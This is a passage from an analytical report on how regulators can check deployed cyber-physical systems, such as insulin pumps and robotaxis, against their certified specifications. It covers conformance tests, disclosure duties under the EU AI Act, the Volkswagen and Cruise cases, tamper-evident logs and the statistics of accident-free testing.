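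A looser definition, (τ, ε)-closeness, allows for delay. Each point on one trace needs a counterpart on the other that is within τ in time and ε in value. With τ set to two minutes, the pump passes. However, anything the manufacturer proved about the model then holds for the pump only in a weaker form. Suppose glucose in the model stays above 70 milligrams per decilitre between 1:00 and 3:00. If τ is 10 minutes and ε is 5 milligrams per decilitre, the patient's glucose is only guaranteed to stay above 65 between 1:10 and 2:50.

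This definition can also miss a change in the order of events that are close together. If the model gives 1 unit and then 2, and the pump gives 2 and then 1 a few minutes apart, the pump may still pass. Skorokhod conformance rules this out by requiring the same order in both traces. But it uses a single number to limit deviations in both time and value, so the result depends on the units. For example, a limit of 5 allows a five-minute deviation if time is measured in minutes, but only five seconds if it is measured in seconds.

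The mathematics cannot supply the tolerances. Two minutes is nothing for an insulin pump and far too long for a car's brakes.

### Specifications that allow a range

Patients and sensors vary, so a realistic specification allows many different traces. Trace conformance, or trace inclusion, requires that the certified model could have produced the whole recorded trace. Reachset conformance is weaker, requiring only that each reading lie within the range the model can reach at that moment.

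Suppose a pump is allowed to deliver either 1 or 2 units per hour, at a constant rate all night. A pump that switches between the two rates every five minutes satisfies reachset conformance, because both rates are allowed at every moment, but it fails trace conformance, because neither permitted pattern switches rates. Rausch and Oehlerking recommend reachset conformance for plain safety limits. If the model cannot reach a dangerous state, a system that conforms to it cannot either. A requirement about order or duration, such as "after a low reading, stop insulin for 30 minutes", generally needs trace conformance.

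Lamrani objects that conformance tests usually return only a pass or a fail. After a failure, engineers are left with two conflicting traces and no explanation. A learned automaton may link the failure to a particular rule, such as a mode change at the wrong glucose level. The automaton itself must be checked first. Ayoughi and colleagues measure the share of fresh traces that their learned state machine accepts, and collect more data if the share falls below a chosen threshold.

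*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) presents a newer method that gives a graded answer by calculating how much uncertainty must be added to a given model before it covers every measured trace. The method keeps the model's equations and widens only the allowances for disturbances, starting conditions and errors, using a linear program that keeps the reachable sets small. The paper also derives a limit on the probability that new behaviour will fall outside the widened model, without assuming a particular distribution. In experiments on two simulated systems and on measurements from an industrial robot, the method's models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than those from the baseline methods, with reachable sets of similar or smaller size.

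Lützow and colleagues designed the method for verification and controller design, but it would also suit a regulator. If the regulator used the certified specification as the starting model, the size of the added allowance would measure how far the device departs from that specification. An allowance that grew from one year to the next would deserve attention even if each year's value was tolerable.

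### When behaviour is partly random

For a device with random behaviour, a regulator may care more about how often something happens than about any single trace. Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021) compare probabilities in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*. For example, the certified model and the real pump conform if, for every time limit t, their probabilities of glucose falling back below 180 within t after a meal differ by less than a chosen tolerance c.

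To test this, the analyst computes the share of meals after which glucose has returned by each time t, once for the model and once for the pump, and finds the largest gap λ between the two curves. If λ is below c, the verdict is that they conform. With n records from one system and m from the other, the confidence in the verdict is at least

H(|λ − c| · √(mn/(m + n))), where H(x) ≈ 1 − 2e^(−2x²).

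With 200 meals from each system, a tolerance of 0.2 and an observed gap of 0.05, x is 1.5 and the confidence is about 98%. If the observed gap is 0.15, x is only 0.5 and the data are inconclusive. The regulator would then need 1,800 meals from each system to reach 98% confidence. The test is a variant of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two distributions are exactly equal. Given enough data, almost any real device would fail the standard test.

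The formula assumes independent records, so 200 meals from five patients provide less evidence than 200 meals from 200 patients. It also assumes that the number of samples is fixed in advance, but Wang and colleagues' procedure keeps drawing samples until the confidence reaches a target. Checking the result repeatedly makes a wrong verdict more likely, and their proof does not seem to allow for this. A regulator would do better to fix the number of records beforehand.

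Large departures from certified behaviour show up in few runs. Wang and colleagues compared a detailed model of a Toyota powertrain with a simplified one that earlier researchers had presented as representative of it. They measured how long the air-to-fuel ratio takes to reach its working range. The gap between the two models' curves was 1.00, the largest possible, and between 8 and 39 simulated runs were enough to reject the claim that the models conform, depending on the tolerance and the confidence required.

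The same test can compare one system under two conditions. Wang and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's emissions software. A regulator could look for differences between the software's behaviour in the laboratory and on the road using only test and field records, without a model of the car.

Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that two systems can satisfy a requirement equally often and still behave completely differently. Two pumps might bring glucose back below 180 equally fast, but one might then let it fall dangerously low. Their definition of conformance gives both systems the same input and requires the distance between the two traces to stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They estimate that probability by ranking observed distances, much as Fan and colleagues ranked the errors of their surrogate.

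Under this stricter definition, a random system can fail to conform to an exact copy of itself, as an example in the same paper shows. If two independent readings are each spread evenly between 0 and 10, they lie within 1 of each other only 19% of the time. Qin and colleagues use the example to argue that equal distributions do not make two systems close, but it also means that a noisy device with no fault could fail a regulator's check. Wang's definition seems better for judging how often patients come to harm, provided that the list of requirements includes every harm that matters. Qin's is better for checking whether a device responds to a given situation as its specification says.

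### Lamrani's four outcomes

Lamrani compares the learned model's reachable set with the certified model's and with the unsafe states. The method assumes that the certified set contains no unsafe states. The comparison has four possible outcomes, which the table illustrates with a thermostat certified to keep a room between 70 and 80 degrees. Temperatures of 90 and above are unsafe, and the learning error is 2 degrees.

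| Learned range | Comparison | Lamrani's conclusion | Within the certified range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 84 | Contains the certified range and stays below 90 | Safe | No, 4 degrees too high |
| 72 to 78 | Covers only part of the certified range and stays below 90 | Uncertain, more data needed | Yes |
| 70 to 91 | Enters the unsafe region by 1 degree, less than the learning error | Uncertain, possibly a learning error | No |
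| 70 to 94 | Enters the unsafe region by 4 degrees, more than the learning error | Unsafe | No |

The first thermostat counts as safe even though it overshoots the certified maximum by twice the learning error, which is more than the error can explain. It has therefore departed from its specification and should fail under Lamrani's own definition of operational safety.

The scheme nearly reverses reachset conformance, which requires the field behaviour to lie inside the certified range. Only the second thermostat meets that standard. Lamrani calls it uncertain because a thermostat that switches at 70 and 80 should reach both temperatures, and a learned model that never does has probably missed something. But if an update had made the thermostat more precise, it would stay in the uncertain category however much data arrived. A regulator would do better to record separately, for each device,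 whether it stays within the certified range and whether it avoids the unsafe states.

A comparison of ranges also leaves out time. If a failing heater took five hours instead of one to warm the room from 70 to 80 degrees, the range would not change, so the regulator would need one of the trace comparisons to detect the delay.

### Are the two guarantees sound?

Lamrani calls the first and last outcomes safety guarantees. The guarantee that a system is safe depends on representative traces. If all the thermostat's records come from winter, the temperature in the learned model may stop at 84 degrees only because no summer sun was shining through the window.

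The verdict also doesn't account for the learning error. The scheme would count a learned range of 70 to 89 as safe, although with an error of 2 degrees the real maximum could be 91. A simple fix is to require the learned range to stop at least 2 degrees short of the unsafe region. The thermostat with a range of 70 to 84 would still pass.

The guarantee that a system is unsafe has a different weakness. Lamrani notes that exact reachable sets are too hard to compute, so the tools produce a set that is somewhat too large. Part of a 4-degree overlap may come from the computation rather than the thermostat. The overestimate makes a "safe" verdict more cautious, but it can also lead a regulator to judge a safe system unsafe.

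Both verdicts need a sound error bound, and the method does not yet have one. Lamrani uses the root mean square error, which is a kind of average. A model that predicts the temperature exactly 99 times out of 100 and is 10 degrees off once has a root mean square error of 1 degree. It would appear to satisfy a limit of 2 degrees, but the one bad prediction might be the one that matters. Small errors in the equations can also build up as the model runs forward in time. Lamrani's thesis leaves the effect of learning error on the reachable set to future work.

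The probability limits of Lützow and colleagues could probably replace this average, because they concern whether a model covers whole new traces. The verdicts would then be probabilities that hold under conditions like those in the records. Until then, an "unsafe" verdict is best treated as a reason to search the records for a real trace that enters the unsafe region, or to test the device under the conditions that lead there.

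### The MiniMed 670G study

Lamrani's main field test used the records of the 60 MiniMed 670G users. The two-mode model that best fitted these records had an error of at most 0.00008 units of insulin per hour on each of five test days, but Lamrani does not break the error down by patient. In the thesis's worked example, the model learned from seven days of data and was tested on nine more. Lamrani calls these days "of simulation", so it is unclear how far the error figure reflects raw patient records.

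According to *Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, the method correctly inferred the pump's automaton. The thesis gives reason for doubt, because the specification in its appendix has five modes:

- automatic background delivery
- a dose for food
- a dose to correct high glucose
- a dose for both
- a suspension of insulin when the pump predicts that glucose will fall below 50 within half an hour

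The two-mode model reproduces the insulin rate very well, but it has no separate suspension mode. A reachable set computed from it might therefore include dangerously low glucose levels that the real pump would prevent.

A tiny error in the insulin rate also doesn't guarantee a small error in glucose, which is the quantity with the safety limit. Lamrani learned the glucose equations from simulated data and found that they would underestimate glucose during the first 420 minutes because they leave out the body's own response to low blood sugar. The learned model is therefore least reliable near the low-glucose limit, one of the limits a safety check has to test.

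The best-known result came from the comparison with the specification. In its automatic background mode, the 670G uses a common type of controller that adds three terms. One is proportional to the gap between glucose and its target, one to the accumulated gap, and one to the rate of change in glucose. Each term has a multiplier, called a gain. The controller scales the sum and subtracts an amount for insulin already in the body. In the specification Lamrani used, the gains are constant.

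Lamrani ran this specification in a simulator of diabetic patients to generate the variables that the pump does not record, then applied the learning method. The learned model matched the early records but not the later ones. Lamrani suspected that the pump was adjusting its own gains. The FDA certification documents did not mention such a mechanism, but the manufacturer's 2014 patent described one. The controller multiplies its gains by 1 + α at the end of each time window if a certain condition holds. The journal article describes the result as detecting a self-adaptation mechanism "not declared explicitly" in the certification documents.

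The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Lamrani supplied the learning method with values of α between −5 and 15 and obtained an exact match for one user over 200 minutes, or about 40 glucose readings. If α can change at every reading, some sequence of values will fit almost any record. Ignoring the deduction for earlier insulin, suppose the fixed controller would give 1 unit per hour at two successive readings, but the record shows 1.3 and then 0.7. Setting α to 0.3 and then −0.3 fits both. The search range also includes values below −1, which would make the controller give less insulin as glucose rises.

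A harder test, run on many users, would be to infer the rule for changing α from one month of data and use it to predict the next month's doses. Lamrani writes that the results "need further investigation".

The misfit may instead have come from the simulated patient, not the pump. The patent shows that the company had designed such a mechanism, but not that this pump contains it. The only FDA document on the 670G in the thesis's bibliography is the agency's public summary of safety and effectiveness data. A manufacturer's application normally also contains confidential material, so the FDA may have known about the mechanism.

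None of this shows that the pump is dangerous. Lamrani compares reachable sets only for a simple simulated artificial pancreas, not for the 670G, and so does not assign the pump to any of the four outcomes. The study did not measure harm to patients either. Self-adjustment might well make the pump safer, because a person's need for insulin changes. But if the gains do change, a regulator can infer little from tests of a controller with fixed gains about how the pump behaves after months of use.

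The study does support following up a misfit. A regulator who found one could ask the manufacturer about it, whereas Lamrani had no power to compel the manufacturer to answer.

### Meals that the pump does not know about

Sometimes a device looks faulty because the patient did not use it as specified. Users of an artificial pancreas are supposed to announce their meals so that it can deliver extra insulin. If they forget, their glucose rises and the dose looks too small, even though the pump has done what its specification requires. A regulator who cannot recognise such episodes may mistake them for pump faults.

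In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) tried to recognise snacks eaten without an insulin dose from glucose and insulin records alone. Their data came from an experimental system that ran on a smartphone, not from the 670G. Only five of the 12 patients who completed the original trial had enough usable records of such snacks, with 55 snacks between them. For each patient, the team turned stretches of glucose and insulin data into greyscale images and trained a neural network to distinguish the period around a snack from a later period without one.

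The network classified 60% to 69% of images correctly, depending on the patient. Guessing would score about 50%, since both classes had the same number of images. The F1 score, which combines the share of snacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.58 to 0.65. If the test images were also split evenly, the accuracy and F1 score for the second patient imply that the network found about three quarters of the snack images but raised false alarms on more than half of the others. For the first patient, it found only about half of the snack images and raised false alarms on about a fifth of the others.

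Even these figures may be too favourable. The team made about 28 images per snack in each class and held back 30% of the data for testing. They do not report keeping all the images of one snack together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the network could score well by recognising snacks it had already seen. All the comparison periods also began two hours after a snack, when glucose may still have been settling, so they were hardly typical of a day or a night without food.

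Ngabonziza and colleagues call the results promising but acknowledge that the detector did poorly for some patients. At this accuracy, a regulator could not use it to determine whether the patient or the pump caused a particular high reading. A record of meals from another source, such as a food diary kept during a sample of weeks, would be more useful for now.

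## What must manufacturers disclose for these checks?

N-HyMn's formal inputs are the traces, a division of the recorded variables into inputs and outputs, the number of modes if known, and the number of times a mode change must appear before it counts. A regulator who received only these could run the method but would struggle to interpret the result. The records alone often fit all three possible reasons Lamrani gives for a mismatch between the learned model and the specification: the device really behaves differently, the regulator has too few traces, or the manufacturer left something important out of the specification.

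### The disclosure list

The table sets out what the learning and comparison methods need in practice.

| The manufacturer supplies | Without it |
|---|---|
| Specification: modes, the condition for each mode change, tolerances | The regulator can check a safety limit but not conformance |
| Adaptive parts: what changes, when, and how far | An approved adjustment looks like a fault, or a fault looks like an adjustment |
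| Traces of inputs, outputs and current mode, with units, sampling rate and any filter | Learned thresholds and equations may be wrong, or impossible to compare with the specification |
| Software version for every trace | Two different controllers merge into a model of neither |
| Operating conditions, both approved and actual | Misuse looks like malfunction, and gaps in coverage go unnoticed |
| Exposure, split by version and conditions | The regulator has counts of events but no rates |
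| Interventions by users, operators and remote staff | The system gets the credit when a person prevents an accident |
| Known faults and gaps in the records | A broken sensor looks like a bad controller |

The current mode is one of the items that are easy to underrate. Lamrani points out that some mode changes depend on a quantity inside the controller, as when the MiniMed 670G suspends insulin because it predicts low glucose. The records don't include that prediction, so if the output then changes smoothly, the learning method does not detect the switch. A manufacturer could prevent this by logging a mode number with each reading, which takes almost no storage and reveals little about how the controller works.

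Manufacturers should state the units of the figures they disclose, so that regulators don't have to guess them. In one of Lamrani's learned models of the 670G, the mealtime insulin rate is 3,461.53 times the carbohydrate entry, with no units given. For an entry of 3.33, that comes to about 11,500. Lamrani mostly gives insulin rates in units per hour, but 11,500 units per hour would kill anyone, since an adult with type 1 diabetes typically needs about 50 units a day. The figure is probably in picomoles per minute, which researchers often use in simulations. That would make it about 1.9 units per minute, a believable rate for a pump delivering a mealtime dose.

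The sampling rate limits what the regulator can check. Readings five minutes apart cannot show whether a pump responds within two minutes. They also don't show exactly when glucose crosses a threshold. If glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre per minute, the first reading below a threshold of 120 may be as low as 110. If the sensor's clock and the pump's clock differ by three minutes, the regulator cannot distinguish that error from a three-minute delay.

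The version number matters most just after an update. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has 2 collisions in 800,000 kilometres on the old software and 8 in 200,000 kilometres on the new. The rates are 2.5 and 40 collisions per million kilometres, but a regulator without version numbers would see only the combined rate of 10 and miss the sixteenfold difference.

Adaptive parts are the hardest to disclose well. Lamrani suspects that manufacturers may be tempted to conceal the very components that have no accepted verification method. The 670G's patent gave so few details of the suspected self-adjustment that Lamrani found it extremely difficult to recover the adjustment rule from traces. But the regulator may not need the rule. If the manufacturer guaranteed that no gain would ever move more than 20% from its certified value, the regulator could compute the reachable set for that whole range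 and use the traces to check whether the gains stayed within that range.

Manufacturers usually describe operating conditions in words. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving them from data instead, using kernels, which are smooth functions that measure how close a new situation is to recorded ones. The same description can serve as a monitor that warns before the system leaves its approved conditions. However, a boundary drawn around data shows where evidence exists, and the system may still be unsafe at some points inside it.

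Human intervention can hide a fault completely. Lamrani describes three flights on which MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, acted on a faulty sensor. Two ended in fatal crashes, but on the third, an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew override the software. A regulator who counted only accidents would have recorded that flight as a success. Missing user actions cause the opposite error. As Ngabonziza and colleagues warn, glucose can rise too high when a patient does not announce a meal to an artificial pancreas, and without a record of the omission, the pump looks at fault.

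### The certification game

A manufacturer may accept every item on the list in principle but still not want to hand it over. Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta propose a "certification game" to settle how much it has to share. In this cooperative process, the manufacturer and certifier check that the specification agrees with the model learned from operation, while the manufacturer keeps its competitive advantage.

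*Optimizing Safety Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), a notice from Skysong Innovations, which licenses Arizona State University's inventions, describes an iterative game between manufacturer and certifier. The manufacturer looks for the best set of information to share, one that permits an accurate safety assessment while keeping internal parameters confidential. The certifier extracts a model from that information and computes the reachable set, aiming for an accurate verdict. Because the game is iterative, the manufacturer may disclose information more than once. The notice gives trade secrets as one reason manufacturers are reluctant to share, and adds that certifiers may not have time to examine a system's internals anyway.

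In the game for an insulin pump, the manufacturer might start by providing traces and the number of modes but keeping the gains secret. The certifier learns a model in which glucose can fall to 55 milligrams per decilitre, below the safety limit of 60, but the learning error is too large to tell whether this could really happen. The certifier then asks for mode labels, which reveal a suspension mode that the first model had missed. In the new model, glucose never falls below 72, so the certifier does not need the gains. The certifier could reasonably stop once no further disclosure could plausibly change the verdict.

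An advantage of this idea is that the amount manufacturers must disclose depends on what the regulator is checking. A regulator may need only traces and a few labels to check one safety limit, but it also needs the specification to check conformance. However, the idea has two problems.

Traces can reveal the design secrets that manufacturers hope to protect by sharing traces instead of design documents. Lamrani's method recovered the 670G's mealtime dosing rule almost exactly from records of carbohydrates and insulin, and a competitor with the same records could do the same. Withholding the design documents therefore protects less than it seems to, and the certifier has to keep the traces and the learned model confidential too.

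The other problem is that the game assumes the manufacturer wants an accurate assessment. Some manufacturers want a favourable one, and they can leave a mode out of both the specification and the traces so that the certifier will not know to ask about it. The game seems well suited to an honest company with valuable secrets, but supervising a dishonest one requires legal duties and independent measurements.

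### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts most duties on the "provider" (roughly the manufacturer) and some on the "deployer" (roughly the operator). The most relevant articles cover high-risk systems, which include many AI safety components in medical devices, as well as systems used for purposes such as hiring.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring and let deployers follow the system's operation. The Act also requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for detecting slow deterioration. For most systems, the Act does not specify variables, units or a sampling rate. A pump that logged only alarms, restarts and updates might therefore satisfy Article 12 without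 giving a regulator any data from which to learn a model.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime and to judge from them whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must base this work on a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027. A document on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange information, lists guidelines on post-market monitoring among those in preparation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the Commission's power to impose a template. The original text required the Commission to adopt a template and a list of elements for the plan by 2 February 2026, and some online copies, including artificialintelligenceact.eu's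 *Chapter IX*, have carried that outdated wording.

The stated reason for the change is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, a binding list of elements could have required exposure figures or a common trace format. Without one, two manufacturers of similar pumps may report data in forms that regulators cannot compare or combine.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines as those leading to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement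 or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if a complete one follows. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For medical devices, Article 73 reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because the reporting rules for devices already cover injuries.

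Article 74 gives authorities full access, including remote access, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. These are mostly development materials. For logs from deployed systems, Article 21 lets an authority make a reasoned request for those the provider controls. If a hospital holds the logs, the authority has to request them from the hospital.

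The Act covers the documents on the disclosure list reasonably well. The technical documentation must identify the system's version and describe any changes the provider has planned in advance, which should cover much self-adjustment. The Act covers the data on the list less well, because it does not expressly require data on exposure or traces of ordinary operation.

Much of this is not yet in force. The 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Its explanation does not mention the separate chapter that contains Articles 72 to 74, but those articles have little to apply to until the rules that define high-risk systems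 take effect.

If one unit of a model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the manufacturer can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An artificial pancreas launched in early 2028 could therefore remain exempt for years. Articles 12 and 72 to 74 also do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, which have their own EU laws. The amendments added machinery to this group, but they require the Commission to write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into the machinery rules by August 2028.

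### Volkswagen's undeclared mode

Legal duties to disclose do not stop a company determined to cheat. US rules already required carmakers applying for approval to describe any device that could reduce the effectiveness of the emission controls, but Volkswagen did not disclose one such device. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software in its diesel cars used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect an official test. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In hybrid automata terms, the cars had an undeclared mode and a guard condition that detected laboratory testing.

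Road tests by outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's defeat device. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University who had driven diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board reported that two Volkswagen models emitted far more on the road than the standard allowed. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to the device in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three US felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of a much larger settlement for buying back cars and compensating owners.

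A regulator can look for this kind of cheating without seeing the software. *Conformance-Based Doping Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dimitrova, Gazda and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as clean if, whenever two inputs stay within set tolerances of each other in time and value, the outputs do too. A car tuned to recognise one exact test should fail this check when the test changes slightly.

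They tried this on a Nissan van with a Renault diesel engine, on rollers in a laboratory. The input was speed over time, and the output was total nitrogen oxides. The van emitted 180 milligrams per kilometre on the standard European test cycle and 204 on a version with some harder acceleration. In another version, the planned speed also swung up and down by 5 kilometres per hour about once every 13 seconds, and the van emitted 584 milligrams per kilometre, more than three times the standard result.

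The tolerance in time mattered because a human driver cannot follow a speed curve exactly. Compared moment by moment, the speeds driven in the standard and swinging tests differed by up to 16.2 kilometres per hour. With a shift of one second, which the official test rules allow, they differed by at most 14.2. With an input tolerance of 15, a moment-by-moment comparison would have rejected the two drives as too different to compare. The comparison that allowed the shift accepted them and flagged the van, because the outputs differed by 404 milligrams against a tolerance of 180.

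Dimitrova and colleagues call this a strong indication of a defeat device, but it is not proof. They drove each cycle only once, and some of the extra pollution may come from harder driving. The swings alone add accelerations of up to about 0.7 metres per second squared, which is sizeable next to the standard cycle's 0.94 in the phases they modified. Repeating the drives, and running the same cycles in a van known to have no defeat device, would help to distinguish the two explanations. Arizona State University also offers a method for generating tests that detect cheating during certification, according to Skysong Innovations.

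### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had recorded its car dragging a pedestrian but did not mention the dragging in its early written reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The crash, Cruise's most serious, happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres.

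On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said the company had not initially shown it footage of the second movement, but Cruise said it had. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had interfered in some of them. It also found that the employees had not described the dragging aloud because they expected the officials to see it in the video.

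Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is very little for a company of this kind. Losing its permits almost certainly hurt Cruise more. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

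Deterrence depends on the chance of discovery as well as the size of the penalty. If hiding a fault saves a company an amount G and the chance of discovery is p, a company that cares only about money is deterred if the loss on discovery exceeds G/p. For a saving of $100 million, the loss has to exceed $1 billion if the chance of discovery is 10%, but only $200 million if it is 50%. Legislators find it hard to set very large fines, and courts may reduce them, so regulators have good reason to try to increase the chance of discovery.

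The Cruise case also suggests what a report should contain. Officials had to rely on a written summary and a video played over an unreliable connection. If the rules had required Cruise to send the regulator the car's complete record within a day, along with its own explanation, leaving the dragging out of that explanation would have achieved little, provided someone at the regulator watched the whole recording.

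### Checking data without publishing them

Manufacturers have legitimate reasons not to release everything. Traces can reveal a control algorithm, as the 670G's dosing rule shows. They can also compromise privacy, because months of glucose readings and insulin doses show when a patient eats, sleeps and exercises. Someone who knows a few of those times may be able to identify the patient even if the name is removed.

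These checks need individual readings. Publishing only averages, the usual way to protect privacy, would hide the glucose reading at which the pump changed mode. Replacing each name with a code is better, because the analyst can still tell which readings belong to the same patient. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random number of weeks gives more protection and preserves the intervals between events. However, it also breaks the link to the date of a software update, so the version number has to stay in the record.

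Privacy rules can also hinder independent checks. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow companies to use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in their systems. Among other conditions, companies must give no other party access to the data and must delete them once the bias is corrected. These protections are sensible, but they prevent an outside auditor from repeating the company's analysis on the same data, and once the data are deleted, not even the company can repeat it.

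Secure access is a compromise in which the data stay on a protected server and approved analysts run their methods there, taking away only the results. Article 74 provides for remote access, which is a step toward this arrangement. Someone has to check the results before they are released, because a learned automaton with exact thresholds can reveal as much as the traces. The regulator also needs to choose its own analysis software, since a manufacturer that controlled both the data and the tools could influence the results.

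None of this helps if the manufacturer has altered the data. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable using a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code that changes unpredictably if the data change at all. Each new record r is combined with the previous code:

h₁ = H(h₀, r₁), h₂ = H(h₁, r₂), and so on.

The device sends its latest code to the regulator every day. If someone later edits, deletes or inserts a record from before a code was sent, the recalculated code will no longer match the regulator's copy. The code reveals practically nothing about the patient or the algorithm, so the manufacturer can send it without disclosing the trace.

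This method protects records only after the device has written them. Volkswagen's software could have produced an intact log of a rigged test. The method also does not show that a sensor was accurate or that the device recorded everything it should have. To check those things, the regulator needs a second source, such as its own roadside measurements or a hospital's records.

The log makes sampling practical, which helps when full reporting would be a heavy burden. An artificial pancreas that takes a reading every five minutes produces about 105,000 readings a year, which would fit on any phone. A driverless car with several cameras can produce terabytes in a day. Sending all of it would be expensive for the company and useless to a regulator with a small staff. The company could instead keep the full traces for a fixed period and send only the codes. The regulator would then pick trips at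 random and request their traces. If the company had altered or deleted 1% of the trips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The company must send the codes before it learns which trips were chosen, because otherwise it could alter the records of those trips first.

Many regulators lack the staff to do such work, so they may turn to outside auditors. The amended AI Act explicitly allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to appoint independent experts and auditors. The office mainly supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. It may also order a company to explain its system and preserve data, and it may copy records, question staff and seal premises. To enforce a formal demand for information, it can impose daily penalties of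 up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

The rules are less consistent on incomplete answers, which were the problem with Cruise. When the AI Office makes a simple request, it must warn the company about fines for incorrect or misleading information, and when it issues a binding decision, it must also warn about incomplete information. But a later article makes incomplete answers to any request punishable. An official who suspected an omission would be safer issuing a decision.

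Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. The law firm that investigated Cruise published an unflattering report, but Cruise had hired the firm itself, and did so after the damage was done. An auditor has a reason to find fewer problems if the manufacturer can replace it for finding too many. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditor and recovering the fee from the manufacturer. The AI Office can already reclaim its supervision costs in cases of non-compliance, but the public would presumably still pay for the audit of a company that passes.

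## How much trouble-free operation shows that a system is safe?

Suppose a manufacturer hands over complete and honest records that show no accidents. How much they show about the system's safety depends on the number of trips, from almost nothing after ten to a good deal after ten million. The regulator can use a short formula to calculate how strong the evidence is.

### The zero-failure bound

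Let p be the probability that a system fails in one trial, where a trial can be a mile, an hour or a dose. If trials are independent, the system gets through n of them without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator chooses a small probability a, and asks for enough trials that a system with failure rate p would get through them all with a probability of at most a. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = a gives

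n = ln(a)/ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/a)/p.

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is about 3. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a manufacturer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence it needs about 4,600.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence means a system whose failure rate exceeds the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe.

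In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Showing a lower injury rate takes far fewer miles because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need to drive under 4 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

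A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would drive 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the rate would do so 74% of the time. A regulator should therefore not treat a failed test as evidence that the fleet is worse than human drivers.

### What one failure does

If the fleet causes one death in those 275 million miles, confidence drops from 95% to 80%. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula. For one failure it comes to

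1 − C ≈ (1 + m)e^(−m),

where C is the confidence and m is the number of failures expected at the limit. Getting back to 95% requires m = 4.74, which is 435 million miles. With two deaths, the fleet needs 578 million.

As with Wang and colleagues' conformance test, the regulator should fix the test's length before it starts. Suppose the manufacturer plans to test for 275 million miles but may extend the test to 435 million if somebody dies. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the limit allows then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

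Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even further, 88 billion miles if their death rate were a tenth of the human rate.

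### Failure rates too low to test

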